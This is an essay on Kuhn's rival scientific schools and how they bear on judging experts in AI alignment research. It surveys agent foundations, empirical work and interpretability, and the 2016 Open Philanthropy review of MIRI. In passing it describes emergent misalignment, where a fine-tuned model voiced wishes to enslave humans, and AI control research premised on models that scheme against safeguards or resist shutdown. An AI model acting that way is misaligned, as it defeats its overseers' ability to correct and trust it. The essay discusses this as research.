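# Rival research schools that certify their own members as experts, and what this means for AI alignment researchers

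## What did Kuhn say about sciences with rival schools?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Many people in this young field call it pre-paradigm science, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, meaning that several schools compete in it and none has set common standards. A school is a group of researchers who share problems, methods and standards that other groups in the same science do not accept. Each school has its own experts, recognised mostly by its own members.

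This becomes a practical problem when somebody outside the schools has to act on an expert's word. Suppose an AI company has a model that writes alignment research, and the model proposes a new way to train its successors to be honest. Researchers who train and test models try the method, find that the resulting systems deceive their users far less often, and praise the work. Researchers who look for mathematical theories of reasoning and goals dismiss the paper because it doesn't explain why the result would hold for systems much more capable than those tested. The head of the company, who is not a specialist of either kind, has to decide whether to let the model run the next stage of the research with little checking.

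The praise in this example is a certification, which is any act by which a group marks someone as an expert, such as accepting their paper, hiring them, funding them or endorsing them in public. Her decision is about handoff, the point at which people let AI systems do alignment research and rely on their judgement about it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a broader version, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions. For that to go well, the AIs must not be scheming against the people who rely on them, and they must be good enough at the key tasks, such as aligning the next generation of systems.

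The essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* suggests two ways to check whether they are good enough. Developers could hold back training data from after 2020 and see whether the AI makes superhuman forecasts or discovers key results in major research fields. They could also talk to the AI, and the essay's author expects it to list many of the author's own mistakes and expects to agree with the criticism. The head of the company cannot get far with this second check, because two specialists can hear the same criticism and one will accept it while the other thinks the AI has missed the point.

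### Optics before Newton and electricity before Franklin

Alignment researchers draw on the account of rival schools in Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Most of that account is in the second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*. Its central term is "paradigm", which means the shared theories, methods, model solutions and standards within which a scientific community works. Kuhn first defined a paradigm more concretely, as a scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that was new enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival ways of working and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. He called the research that such followers then do "normal science".

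Optics had rival schools before Newton, and afterwards had a shared view of light that changed over time. In the eighteenth century physicists learned that light was particles, in the nineteenth that it was a wave, and in the twentieth that it was photons, but in each period nearly everyone in the field held the same view. Before Newton, one group held that light was particles given off by bodies. Another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and another believed the eye sent out something that interacted with the medium. Each group drew on a wider philosophy, usually a version of Epicurus's, Aristotle's or Plato's, and treated the optical effects that its own theory explained best as central to the subject. It patched the theory to cover other effects, or left them for later.

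Kuhn wrote that the members of these schools were scientists, and that Newton drew on concepts, phenomena and techniques they had contributed. Yet he called the sum of their work "something less than science". A writer on optics could take no common body of belief for granted, so he rebuilt the field from its foundations. He was also fairly free to choose which experiments to build on, since there was no standard set that every writer had to explain. He spent a good part of the resulting book arguing with the other schools.

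The electricians of the early eighteenth century were in the same position, although most of them read one another's work. One group treated attraction and the electricity produced by rubbing as basic. It explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered, for as long as it could. A second, rather small group considered repulsion as basic as attraction, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group started from conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

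Kuhn argued that rival schools did not all start from the same facts because, without a paradigm, every fact that might bear on a subject looks about as relevant as every other, and people gather whatever is at hand. The "natural histories" of the seventeenth century, which were catalogues of observations in the manner of Francis Bacon, listed heating by mixture alongside the warmth of dung heaps. Yet almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it, because this effect, which is electrical repulsion, looked mechanical. Nobody can select or criticise observations without some prior belief about what matters, and if people can't get one from the facts, they take it from a philosophy, a neighbouring science or the accidents of their own lives. Kuhn was surprised that the resulting differences ever go away.

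The rivalry usually ends because one school wins. The believers in an electrical fluid had a theory that explained attraction and repulsion badly, but it gave some of them the idea of bottling the fluid. This led at least two investigators, working independently in the early 1740s, to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin tried to explain the jar almost from the start of his electrical work. His success was the most effective argument for his theory, even though the theory still could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Once electricians agreed on which experiments were worth doing, they stopped repeating the fundamentals and went on to more exact work. The profession ignored those who held out. Franklin reported that Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to see himself the last of his sect,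 apart from one pupil.

### What it means for standards to be incompatible

After Franklin, electricians could disagree about an answer and still agree on what would settle it. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity was two fluids, not one, and the profession remained split over this for many years. But both sides soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, treated them as equivalent, and went on using Franklin's work. The schools before Franklin disagreed even about which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as solving one.

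The reception of Newton's theory of gravity shows the difference. By the middle of the seventeenth century, the new natural philosophers had rejected explanations by inner natures. They regarded it as wordplay to say that a stone falls because its nature draws it to the centre of the universe. For them, a proper explanation could mention only the size, shape, position and motion of particles that push one another by contact. Newton's theory relied on an attraction between all bodies and offered no mechanism for it, so by this standard it left the main problem unsolved, and many rejected it for that reason. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most scientists had accepted attraction as a basic property of matter and no longer saw a problem to solve. A better measurement of a planet's orbit would not have settled the dispute, since both sides could have accepted it.

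Kuhn argued in his ninth chapter that scientists learn theory, methods and standards together, so two schools that disagree about what is a problem and what is a solution will "talk through each other". Each paradigm will more or less satisfy its own criteria and fall short of a few of its opponent's. The arguments for each paradigm are therefore partly circular, and although they can persuade, they cannot compel anyone who rejects the premises. No paradigm solves all of its problems, and no two leave the same ones unsolved, so scientists also have to judge which problems it is more important to have solved. Kuhn wrote that in the choice between paradigms "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community".

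He was writing there about revolutions in established sciences, where a new paradigm challenges an old one. But in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn also describes the schools of a young science as constantly questioning one another's foundations, and says that progress in such a period is very hard to see except inside a school. However, he thought the disagreement over problems and solutions was significant but incomplete, and he listed values that scientists of different specialties share, such as accurate prediction. He added that when Lavoisier's chemistry competed with Priestley's, few contemporaries took more than a decade to decide which fitted the facts better.

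### The correction of 1969 and Masterman's distinction

In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn said that early schools have paradigms too. He was withdrawing a view that readers could take from his 1962 text, that early schools have no paradigm and a science matures when it gets its first one. He now said that the nature of the paradigm changes as a science matures. A mature science's paradigm helps its members identify challenging puzzles, gives them clues to the solutions, and assures them that a clever enough practitioner will succeed.

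The postscript also fixed a circular definition. Kuhn had defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares, and a community as the people who share a paradigm. He now proposed to find the communities first, by looking at who attends the same conferences, who exchanges drafts and who cites whom, and then to ask what the members have in common. He guessed this would typically turn up groups of perhaps a hundred people, and that the ablest scientists would belong to several. Schools are communities that approach the same subject from incompatible viewpoints. He thought they were much rarer in the sciences than in other fields, and that competition between them in the sciences usually ended quickly.

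According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, his clarification of the term was in part a response to Margaret Masterman, who worked at the Cambridge Language Research Unit and came to the question from the computer sciences. Her essay, *The Nature of a Paradigm*, appeared in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). She admired Kuhn's book and counted at least twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in it. (Kuhn, in his reply, made it twenty-two.)

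Masterman objected that Kuhn's account of early science failed to separate conditions that have little in common. In a science with no paradigm, people collect the facts within easy reach, everyone starts from the beginning, and the result is barely distinguishable from philosophy. When a science has several paradigms, its researchers already have techniques that work. Each technique creates a sub-field in which people solve puzzles and make progress, sometimes with quite advanced technology. But each sub-field is obviously narrower than the subject everyone set out to understand, and the techniques define that subject in conflicting ways. So researchers keep arguing over fundamentals, and the field as a whole makes no lasting progress. Masterman placed the psychology, social science and information science of her day in this condition. She thought it ends when someone finds a deeper but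 cruder paradigm, and the shallower ones either collapse or become attached to it.

This distinction is more useful for anyone who has to judge experts. A science without any paradigm has little specialised skill to certify, but in a science with several the skill is real, because a researcher who solves one of the school's puzzles has passed a test that a less able colleague might have failed. It is still an open question whether the puzzles have much to do with the subject. Masterman warned that researchers who follow a fashion can start imitating one another and settle into routine puzzle-solving before anybody has examined whether the technique suits the field. She added that computers can make such work look efficient when it isn't. She hoped that such lines of research eventually collapse, but conceded that only hindsight can distinguish a single new line of research from the start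 of a new science.

### From rival standards to rival experts

Kuhn came closest to a theory of certification in the last chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, where he asked what a scientific community must be like if science is to advance. A scientist's solutions, he wrote, must satisfy a well-defined group of professional equals, and that group is the exclusive judge of achievement. Scientists may not appeal its judgement to rulers or the public. The group can judge only if training and experience have given its members some common basis for unequivocal judgement. To doubt that they have one, he said, would be to admit that incompatible standards of scientific achievement exist.

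In a science of rival schools, colleagues in different schools judge work by different standards. If only colleagues can judge a scientist's work, then "expert" may mean only "expert by this school's standards". The researchers who praised the company's model vouched that it does well by their standards, and the theorists who dismissed it denied that it does well by theirs. Both groups can be right, and the head of the company still does not know whether the training method will work on a more capable system.

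This argument takes its premises from Kuhn, who held that schools differ in their standards, that communities validate scientific knowledge, and that no authority stands above those communities. The conclusion goes further than he did. He based his picture of the community as sole judge on normal science, and he did not say that each school of a young science has the same authority over its own members. Given what he wrote about the opticians before Newton, he would probably have resisted the harsher conclusion that a school's experts are experts in nothing, so the conclusion should be only that they may be.

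Kuhn was also a historian looking back on a finished dispute when he asked how the electricians came to agree, whereas the company has to choose while the dispute is going on. He observed that engineers and many doctors must work on urgent problems whether or not they have suitable tools, while scientists can choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve. He thought this freedom was one reason mature science moves quickly. Alignment research looks more like engineering in this respect, because its results have to be ready before the systems they are meant for.

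An outsider also can't tell from a field's journals and societies whether its members share a paradigm. According to Kuhn, a science usually gained specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum when it first accepted a single paradigm. But he limited this claim to the period before such things became prestigious in themselves, and he excluded fields like medicine and technology, which exist mainly to meet an outside need. A field today can therefore have conferences, peer review and famous researchers before its members agree on what a good paper is.

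## What does each alignment camp count as good work?

Alignment researchers fall roughly into three camps. Agent foundations researchers look for mathematical theories of reasoning, goals and agency that would hold for any intelligent system, however it is built. Empirical researchers train and test machine-learning models and judge methods by measured results. Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of trained neural networks. In the example of the company whose AI model writes alignment research, the empirical camp praised the model's paper and the agent foundations camp dismissed it. An interpretability researcher would probably have asked what the new training method had changed inside the systems.

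### Agent foundations

This camp wants to know what an agent is and what a very capable one would do. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) says that he works by reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking hard, and trying to state and prove theorems. He has never felt that he needed an experiment next. Powerful agents don't exist yet, he thinks building one would be fatally dangerous by default, and existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he is after. He also believes that researchers already have the information they need. They know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but they don't understand what follows from it, such as the way many AI systems would seek the same intermediate goals (resources, say, or protection from shutdown) whatever their final goals were.

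Altair admits that he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects to study, so his research group, Dovetail, describes many of its problems as "deconfusion" or finding definitions. For example, a corrigible AI is one that lets its developers correct it or switch it off, but this description leaves unclear whether a system counts as corrigible if it would obey the off switch but has talked its developers out of wanting to press it. Without a definition that settles such cases, nobody could rely on a proof that a design is corrigible.

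Altair's model for this kind of research is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Mathematicians then had an informal idea of a mechanical procedure as a list of steps that a clerk could follow without any insight. David Hilbert had asked for one that would decide whether any given statement of logic is provable. To prove that none exists, you first have to define what counts as a procedure. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules, and argued that it could do anything the clerk could. He then proved that no such machine can answer Hilbert's question for every statement. The proof required no experiments, and it applies to both clerks and silicon chips.

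Altair hopes for a definition of agency that works like Turing's definition of computation, so that theorems about agents would hold for AI systems nobody has built. He writes that Turing was trying to make better computers possible, but Turing's 1936 paper was about a problem in logic, which makes it a slightly awkward precedent for research with a practical deadline. The camp's own best-known result has a similar form. "Logical Induction" defines good reasoning about unproved mathematical statements, then shows that a procedure can meet the definition.

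A contribution to agent foundations therefore needs a valid proof and definitions that capture real agents. Other mathematicians can check the proof, but it is much harder to check whether the definitions fit. The essay *Disagreements about Alignment* discusses John Wentworth's selection theorems, which are proofs about what kinds of agents a selection pressure, such as natural selection, will produce in a given environment. Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers produce knowledge, listed questions to ask before relying on these theorems, even when the proofs are valid. One is whether a theorem proved for an idealised environment applies to the real world. Another is whether a theorem about what happens "most of the time" counts cases in a realistic way.

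Much of this work appears on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where readers vote posts and comments up or down. The votes don't reflect only the camp's own judgment. The top-scoring comment under Altair's post came from an anonymous critic of agent foundations who doesn't work on AI safety. Funders also judge the work. Those backing the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's project for a mathematical theory of agents, include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two British government bodies, ARIA and the AI Security Institute. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a survey of research agendas in the year to 30 November 2025, estimates that the equivalent of three full-time people work on Kosoy's agenda. It puts several neighbouring agendas at between one and ten people each, so anyone qualified to judge a result probably knows its author.

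### The empirical camp

Researchers in the empirical camp ask how, and how much, a given kind of training changes a model's behaviour. They admire the 2025 study of "emergent misalignment" by Jan Betley and colleagues. Betley's team further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user hadn't been told about. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious or alarming, such as the view that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

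A measurement like this is worth little without baselines, which are results from comparable cases that lack the suspected cause. To check whether any further training on code would have this effect, the researchers trained another copy on code without the flaws, and it behaved normally. To check whether flawed code was enough by itself, they trained a third copy on flawed code that users had requested for a computer security class, and it didn't become generally malicious either. The effect seems to depend on the model learning to harm a user who hadn't asked for flawed code. These controls make the paper persuasive because each rules out an explanation that a sceptical reader would have thought of.

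The camp also wants replication, since an effect could depend on one model or one set of questions. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice instead of bad code. The Shallow Review lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment for the year it covers.

Betley and colleagues acknowledged that they had no full explanation of the effect. The empirical camp saw that as a reason to do more experiments, and didn't need a theory of goals to recognise the paper as good work. Somebody in agent foundations could accept all its results and still say that it leaves the main question open, because it doesn't tell us which other kinds of training would have the same effect, or whether a much more capable model would react the same way.

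Companies certify many of the people in this camp by hiring them. The Shallow Review lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 12 from OpenAI. Conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML also certify empirical researchers, although most of their reviewers are machine learning researchers who don't specialise in alignment. The largest part of the camp works on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models until their outputs improve. These people may hardly think of themselves as a camp, and the survey's *Methodology* page describes iterative alignment as enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious. Someone who does this work for a living can be an expert by industry standards without any alignment researcher having said so.

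### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers ask how a network produces its output. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses induction heads as its example of an answer. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and components called attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens. Given the series A B A B A, a model will usually predict B. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues explained this by pairs of attention heads that together find an earlier A and look up the token that came after it, which the model then predicts. This is a piece of a program that a person can read, and it formed during training without anyone writing it.

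Researchers can also test the explanation by switching off the heads. If the model then stops continuing such patterns, they have evidence that the heads produce this behavior. This kind of test, called a causal intervention, is the strictest form of the camp's standard. Interpretability researchers came to want it after weaker evidence had misled them. One popular method was the probe, a small model trained to read information, such as a word's grammatical role, from the network's internal values. Early probes scored well, but Saphra and Wiegreffe report that without proper experimental design, many seemed to extract more information from random values than from a trained network. A good score therefore didn't show that the network had learned the information, and a network may never use information it has learned.

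Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The narrowest is explanation by causal mechanisms. Some researchers want to narrow it further and accept only a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, the induction heads would not be enough, because someone would still have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern. The other three meanings are any study of a model's internals, any work by a particular community regardless of method, and all interpretability research.

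The mechanistic interpretability community is the newer of two interpretability communities. The older one came from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Its members began publishing analyses of neural language models in 2016, started their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and got a track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2020. That same year Chris Olah, who studied image models, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from the dominant method at the time, which highlighted the pixels that most affected a model's output. The community that formed around his approach moved on to language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside the study of language or outside machine learning altogether, often because they feared that AI might cause human extinction. Until mid-2023 they mostly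 shared results on blogs and forums or at invitation-only workshops, and some alignment researchers argued against publishing at all, in case the findings made AI more powerful.

Members of the older community complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide described mechanistic work as distinct in its culture and "research taste". Activation patching is a technique for copying internal values from one run of a network into another to see what changes. The guide counted the technique as mechanistic, but not the paper that Nanda credited with it.

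The newer community also had its own ways of certifying people. The MATS fellowship, a training programme for alignment researchers, became a main way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning, and charities linked to effective altruism gave out millions of dollars in grants. Many researchers in the older community eventually adopted the word "mechanistic", and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that students and funding were part of the reason.

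Saphra and Wiegreffe are on one side of this dispute. They cite their own earlier papers as part of the older tradition, and much of their evidence of bad feeling comes from tweets. They also assign papers to a community by how the lead authors entered the field, so they partly assume the social division they describe. Nanda's guide is stronger evidence because he belongs to the other side. If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, the two groups used much the same methods and had the same arguments about correlation and causation, but each recognised different people. Kuhn's method of tracing citations and conferences would have distinguished the two groups, but it would not have shown that their standards were incompatible, and they mostly weren't.

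### Where three camps are too few

The Shallow Review sorts roughly 70 agendas under its own headings rather than into these three camps. The headings include black-box safety (work on a model's behaviour), white-box safety (work on its internals), theory and evaluations. The year before, the main division was between "control" and "understanding". The review says an agenda can be held together by its methods, its aims or just who works with whom, and it lists some people under more than one agenda. Geoffrey Irving, for instance, appears under a black-box agenda that uses existing models to align later ones and under a theoretical one that seeks mathematical guarantees. Jacob Steinhardt appears under training methods and under methods for finding out what a model knows from its internals.

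Each camp is also divided internally. In interpretability, some researchers want to reverse-engineer networks completely. The survey's entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes others who use lightweight tools on concrete safety problems and judge those tools by measured success on test tasks. This standard is close to the empirical camp's. The survey lists Lee Sharkey under both approaches.

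Researchers in the empirical camp disagree about how hostile a model to plan for. Those who work on "control" assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards, and ask whether people could still get useful work out of it. The survey, which lists 22 outputs for control, labels this approach worst-case and the usual training methods average-case. A training method that makes bad behaviour rarer succeeds by the average-case standard, but it may not impress a control researcher, since a hostile model could save its bad behaviour for when it would do the most damage.

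Some work doesn't belong to any of the camps. Researchers in "guaranteed-safe AI" want AI systems to produce plans or software with a quantitative guarantee that the output meets a formal safety specification. They use proofs, as agent foundations researchers do, but their proofs are about a particular output and require a model of the world that output will act on. Steve Byrnes studies how circuits in the human brain produce social and moral instincts, hoping to design AI along similar lines. Other researchers start from institutions or from societies of many AIs, and doubt that a single system is the right thing to align.

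Surveys of researchers' opinions don't show how people divide by camp. The questionnaire in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) offers four research areas, and the one called "technical" includes model training, alignment, interpretability and proofs, so a theorist and an experimentalist would tick the same box. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found a division between employees of the leading AI companies and academics. The company researchers regularly discussed self-improving AI with their colleagues, while the academics were sceptical. A study of this size can show that such a division exists, but not how common each view is. It also doesn't show whether agent foundations and the empirical camp would divide in the same way.

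### Is alignment research pre-paradigmatic?

People who call the field pre-paradigmatic usually mean roughly what Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* does, that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Dovetail applies this to both alignment research as a whole and agent foundations, but says people generally agree on the phenomena and problems for which agent foundations is trying to find a paradigm. This agreement makes them a little unlike Kuhn's opticians, who each took different effects to be central to their subject.

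In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argued that interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. These fields supplied the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread across many neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. The methods have precedents too. Researchers study an artificial neuron by looking for the inputs that excite it most, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with neurons in the brain in 1959. They also switch off parts of a network, much as neuroscientists have cooled or burned parts of a brain.

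Neuroscience and interpretability often have the same standard for a good paper. In both fields, showing that a neuron takes part in an interesting representation counts as a contribution. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported one that responded to Donald Trump.

Sharkey also divided the history of interpretability into "waves", which he treats as small paradigms inside the large one. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers only had to show that networks contained some structure a person could understand. That wave ran into trouble because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists had known of such neurons for years, possibly since 1998, and Sharkey thinks the crisis arose because interpretability researchers had failed to borrow this particular idea. The second wave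 began in 2022 with the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons, and researchers looked for features in patterns of activity across many neurons.

By June 2025 he thought this wave was in crisis too, partly because of negative results on sparse autoencoders, its main tool, and partly because nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. He suggested his own team's method as the remedy, but said it was not yet reliable enough to prove the point. In his history, researchers share puzzles and notice together when the solutions stop working, which in Kuhn's scheme happens to communities that have a paradigm.

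But Sharkey conceded that the answer depends on where one places the field. He sees it as a branch of neuroscience because of how he came to it. If it is seen as part of machine learning, he wrote, it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", since it has had to fight for recognition there and is still trying to establish agreed facts, concepts and practices. He later added that he wasn't sure the question much affected what anyone should do.

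In the comments, Adam Shai guessed that people who call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" mostly mean it lacks a useful or good paradigm. TsviBT more or less confirmed this. He asked what other word Sharkey would propose for a field with no satisfactory paradigm for "the parts of the field-to-be that really matter", and later explained that he meant a field without a good and relevant paradigm yet.

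Sharkey and TsviBT can both be right. Kuhn said in 1969 that early schools have paradigms, so alignment research may still be in the early stage even though interpretability has one. Sharkey's argument also gives some support to the complaint about relevance, because he says computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress despite many years of research. A researcher can meet that field's standards by finding a neuron for a celebrity, but the head of the company learns nothing from this about whether a system will deceive her.

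Masterman's account of a science with several paradigms fits interpretability and the empirical camp fairly well. Both have techniques that work and puzzles that a competent person can solve, but it is doubtful how much of the original problem those puzzles cover. Agent foundations fits less well. Its members agree on what a valid proof is, but they are still looking for the things to prove theorems about. In a dialogue with Elizabeth about how paradigms form, Alex Altair said it was unclear to him what a paradigm for agent foundations would be, since the field is more like mathematics than like science. He thought areas of mathematics could have paradigms if a paradigm is just a set of methods that people agree will solve problems.

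There is also evidence against treating the camps as rival schools. Altair wrote approvingly that other kinds of AI safety research can usefully experiment on existing models because they address different questions. Chemists and astronomers also have different standards without being rivals. Some certifying bodies serve more than one camp. The Shallow Review lists Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, as a funder of emergent misalignment research, several interpretability agendas and theoretical work. MATS trains interpretability researchers and also paid for the interviews on automated AI research.

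Researchers from different places can agree on a list of priorities, too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) went through several rounds of comments from dozens of researchers and from people in governments and civil society. But it was meant to bring together points of broad consensus, so it is a poor place to look for disagreement. The Shallow Review records which problems each agenda might solve, and this required choosing a list of problems. According to its page *Orthodox Problems* (2025), the list reflects one particular view of the field. By that list, 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values and only six address the problem that a goal-directed system has reasons to resist correction. Someone with a different view would have drawn up a different list and perhaps found different gaps.

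The camps can coexist while each answers its own question, but they become rivals when they judge the same thing, such as whether a training method will keep a much more capable system honest.

### Disputes about standards and disputes about facts

Even then, many of their disagreements are about facts, whereas Kuhn's schools disagreed about standards, so better information would not have been enough to reconcile them. If one researcher expects dangerous AI within three years and another expects it in thirty, they will favour different research, but they may agree completely on what a good result looks like. They disagree about a fact that time will settle. The same is true of the company researchers and academics who disagreed about whether AI will soon automate AI research.

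In alignment research the two are hard to separate, because some of the facts can't be known until it is too late to use them. *Disagreements about Alignment* gives as examples whether interpretability will stop working on systems more capable than people, and whether any sufficiently general AI has an interest in resisting being switched off. It argues that the biggest obstacle to agreement is how much experiments on today's systems can show about later ones. One extreme view is that a method that aligns today's systems will align their successors, which makes alignment an ordinary experimental science, and the other is that success today is no evidence at all. Most researchers are somewhere in between, and an optimist may think an experiment shows that a problem is solved when a pessimist does not.

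Much of this apparent dispute about standards is a disagreement over whether results from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Experiments can test part of that forecast now by checking whether findings on small models hold for larger ones. They can't test all of it, because a system more capable than its overseers might behave differently as a result of that capability. The Shallow Review similarly uses its worst-case and average-case labels to record how optimistic an agenda is, although they look like standards of proof. A researcher who became convinced that AI systems won't scheme against their developers would have less reason to demand methods that work against a schemer.

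The argument under Altair's post is also partly about facts. His anonymous critic wrote that for every mathematical model that captures something real, a vast number of similar-looking ones don't, and that only experiments can tell them apart. The critic added that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, so a theory of agency that has no implications for either is unlikely to be right about a future system. Altair thinks that current models don't show the phenomenon he studies, which is a factual claim about those models.

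The critic also quoted Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, who compared two views of how to study intelligence. If intelligence is like the motion of the planets, people who insist on a simple mathematical rule will eventually succeed, even if their first rules are wrong. If it is more like human happiness or the success of start-ups, they could spend a long time on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Which comparison is better is also a question about what intelligence is like, and nobody knows the answer yet.

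Another commenter, aysja, defended Altair's approach by listing ideas that came largely from thinking, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic replied that such ideas became reliable only after experiments had corrected the early versions and eliminated their competitors. Both accept the history, but they disagree about what to call the stage before the experiments and how much credit researchers deserve before anyone can test their ideas. The critic asked why anybody should give agent foundations researchers money or status if their mathematics never has to be tested.

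This part of the dispute resembles the one over Newton's gravity. Suppose the theorists and experimentalists who read the AI model's paper agreed on every forecast, including how capable the next systems will be and how likely the training method is to work on them. The theorists could still say that a method isn't a solution if nobody can explain why it works. The experimentalists could reply that a method with a good record is a solution, and that a theorem about idealised agents is at best a reason to hope for one.

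## What happened when the camps judged each other's work?

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked outsiders to judge agent foundations research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the risks of advanced AI for many years while few others did. MIRI wasn't part of academia and its papers often didn't fit any branch of computer science, so Open Philanthropy thought few people clearly had the background to assess them, and it set up a fairly extensive review. Both sides then published much of what they had written, including MIRI's predictions of how the reviews would turn out.

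### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff's work, because it wanted to know what the next person MIRI hired might contribute.

Four of the results dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, nobody knows whether the decimal digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7. A sensible probability is about one in ten, but standard probability theory requires 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the definition of π. "Inductive Coherence" presented a method for assigning probabilities that fit the logical relations between statements, so that if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities never add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with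 Unbounded Delays" presented a method that learns from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, it should give a 5 and a 3 the same probability in some distant position. The other two were "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

The fifth result, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about self-reference in HOL, a formal logic for software that checks proofs. A program might install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe, and the new version must do the same for its own successor. The program then has to reason about proofs in its own logic, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that avoids the problem for any fixed number of versions, but each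 extra version requires a stronger assumption about infinite sets.

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Each of the four written papers was read by two of them. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers, usually two to a paper. Only one outside reviewer read the HOL paper, because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people with the right training. Logical induction got no outside review. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer who also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

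The two groups answered different questions. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the outside academics whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computing time. He didn't ask them about AI risk. He asked the advisers how much progress the results made on MIRI's own agenda, regardless of what they thought of that agenda, and how much similar results in the future would help with AI risk.

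The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as the notable exception. The advisers' discussion suggested the work as a whole was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They thought a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done. They generally didn't believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risk, though some thought versions of the research could be valuable.

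Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. It wrote that a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the amount that would most accurately signal its attitude. Part of the money was for things other than the papers, such as MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and the time its staff spent on the review.

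Open Philanthropy also doubted its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. But he had collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy had avoided older papers partly because he might have worked on them. An outsider can't easily tell whether someone close to a school likes its work because he understands it or because he shares its taste.

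### What MIRI expected

Before the reviews went out, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the results. Nate Soares, then its executive director, gave probabilities that outside reviewers would think each paper good, bad or "meh". He published these forecasts and his replies to the reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The outcomes below come mostly from Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which contains five outside reviews and four by advisers.

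| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | An important milestone that few people could have attempted |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both thought it easy and found fault with the proofs |
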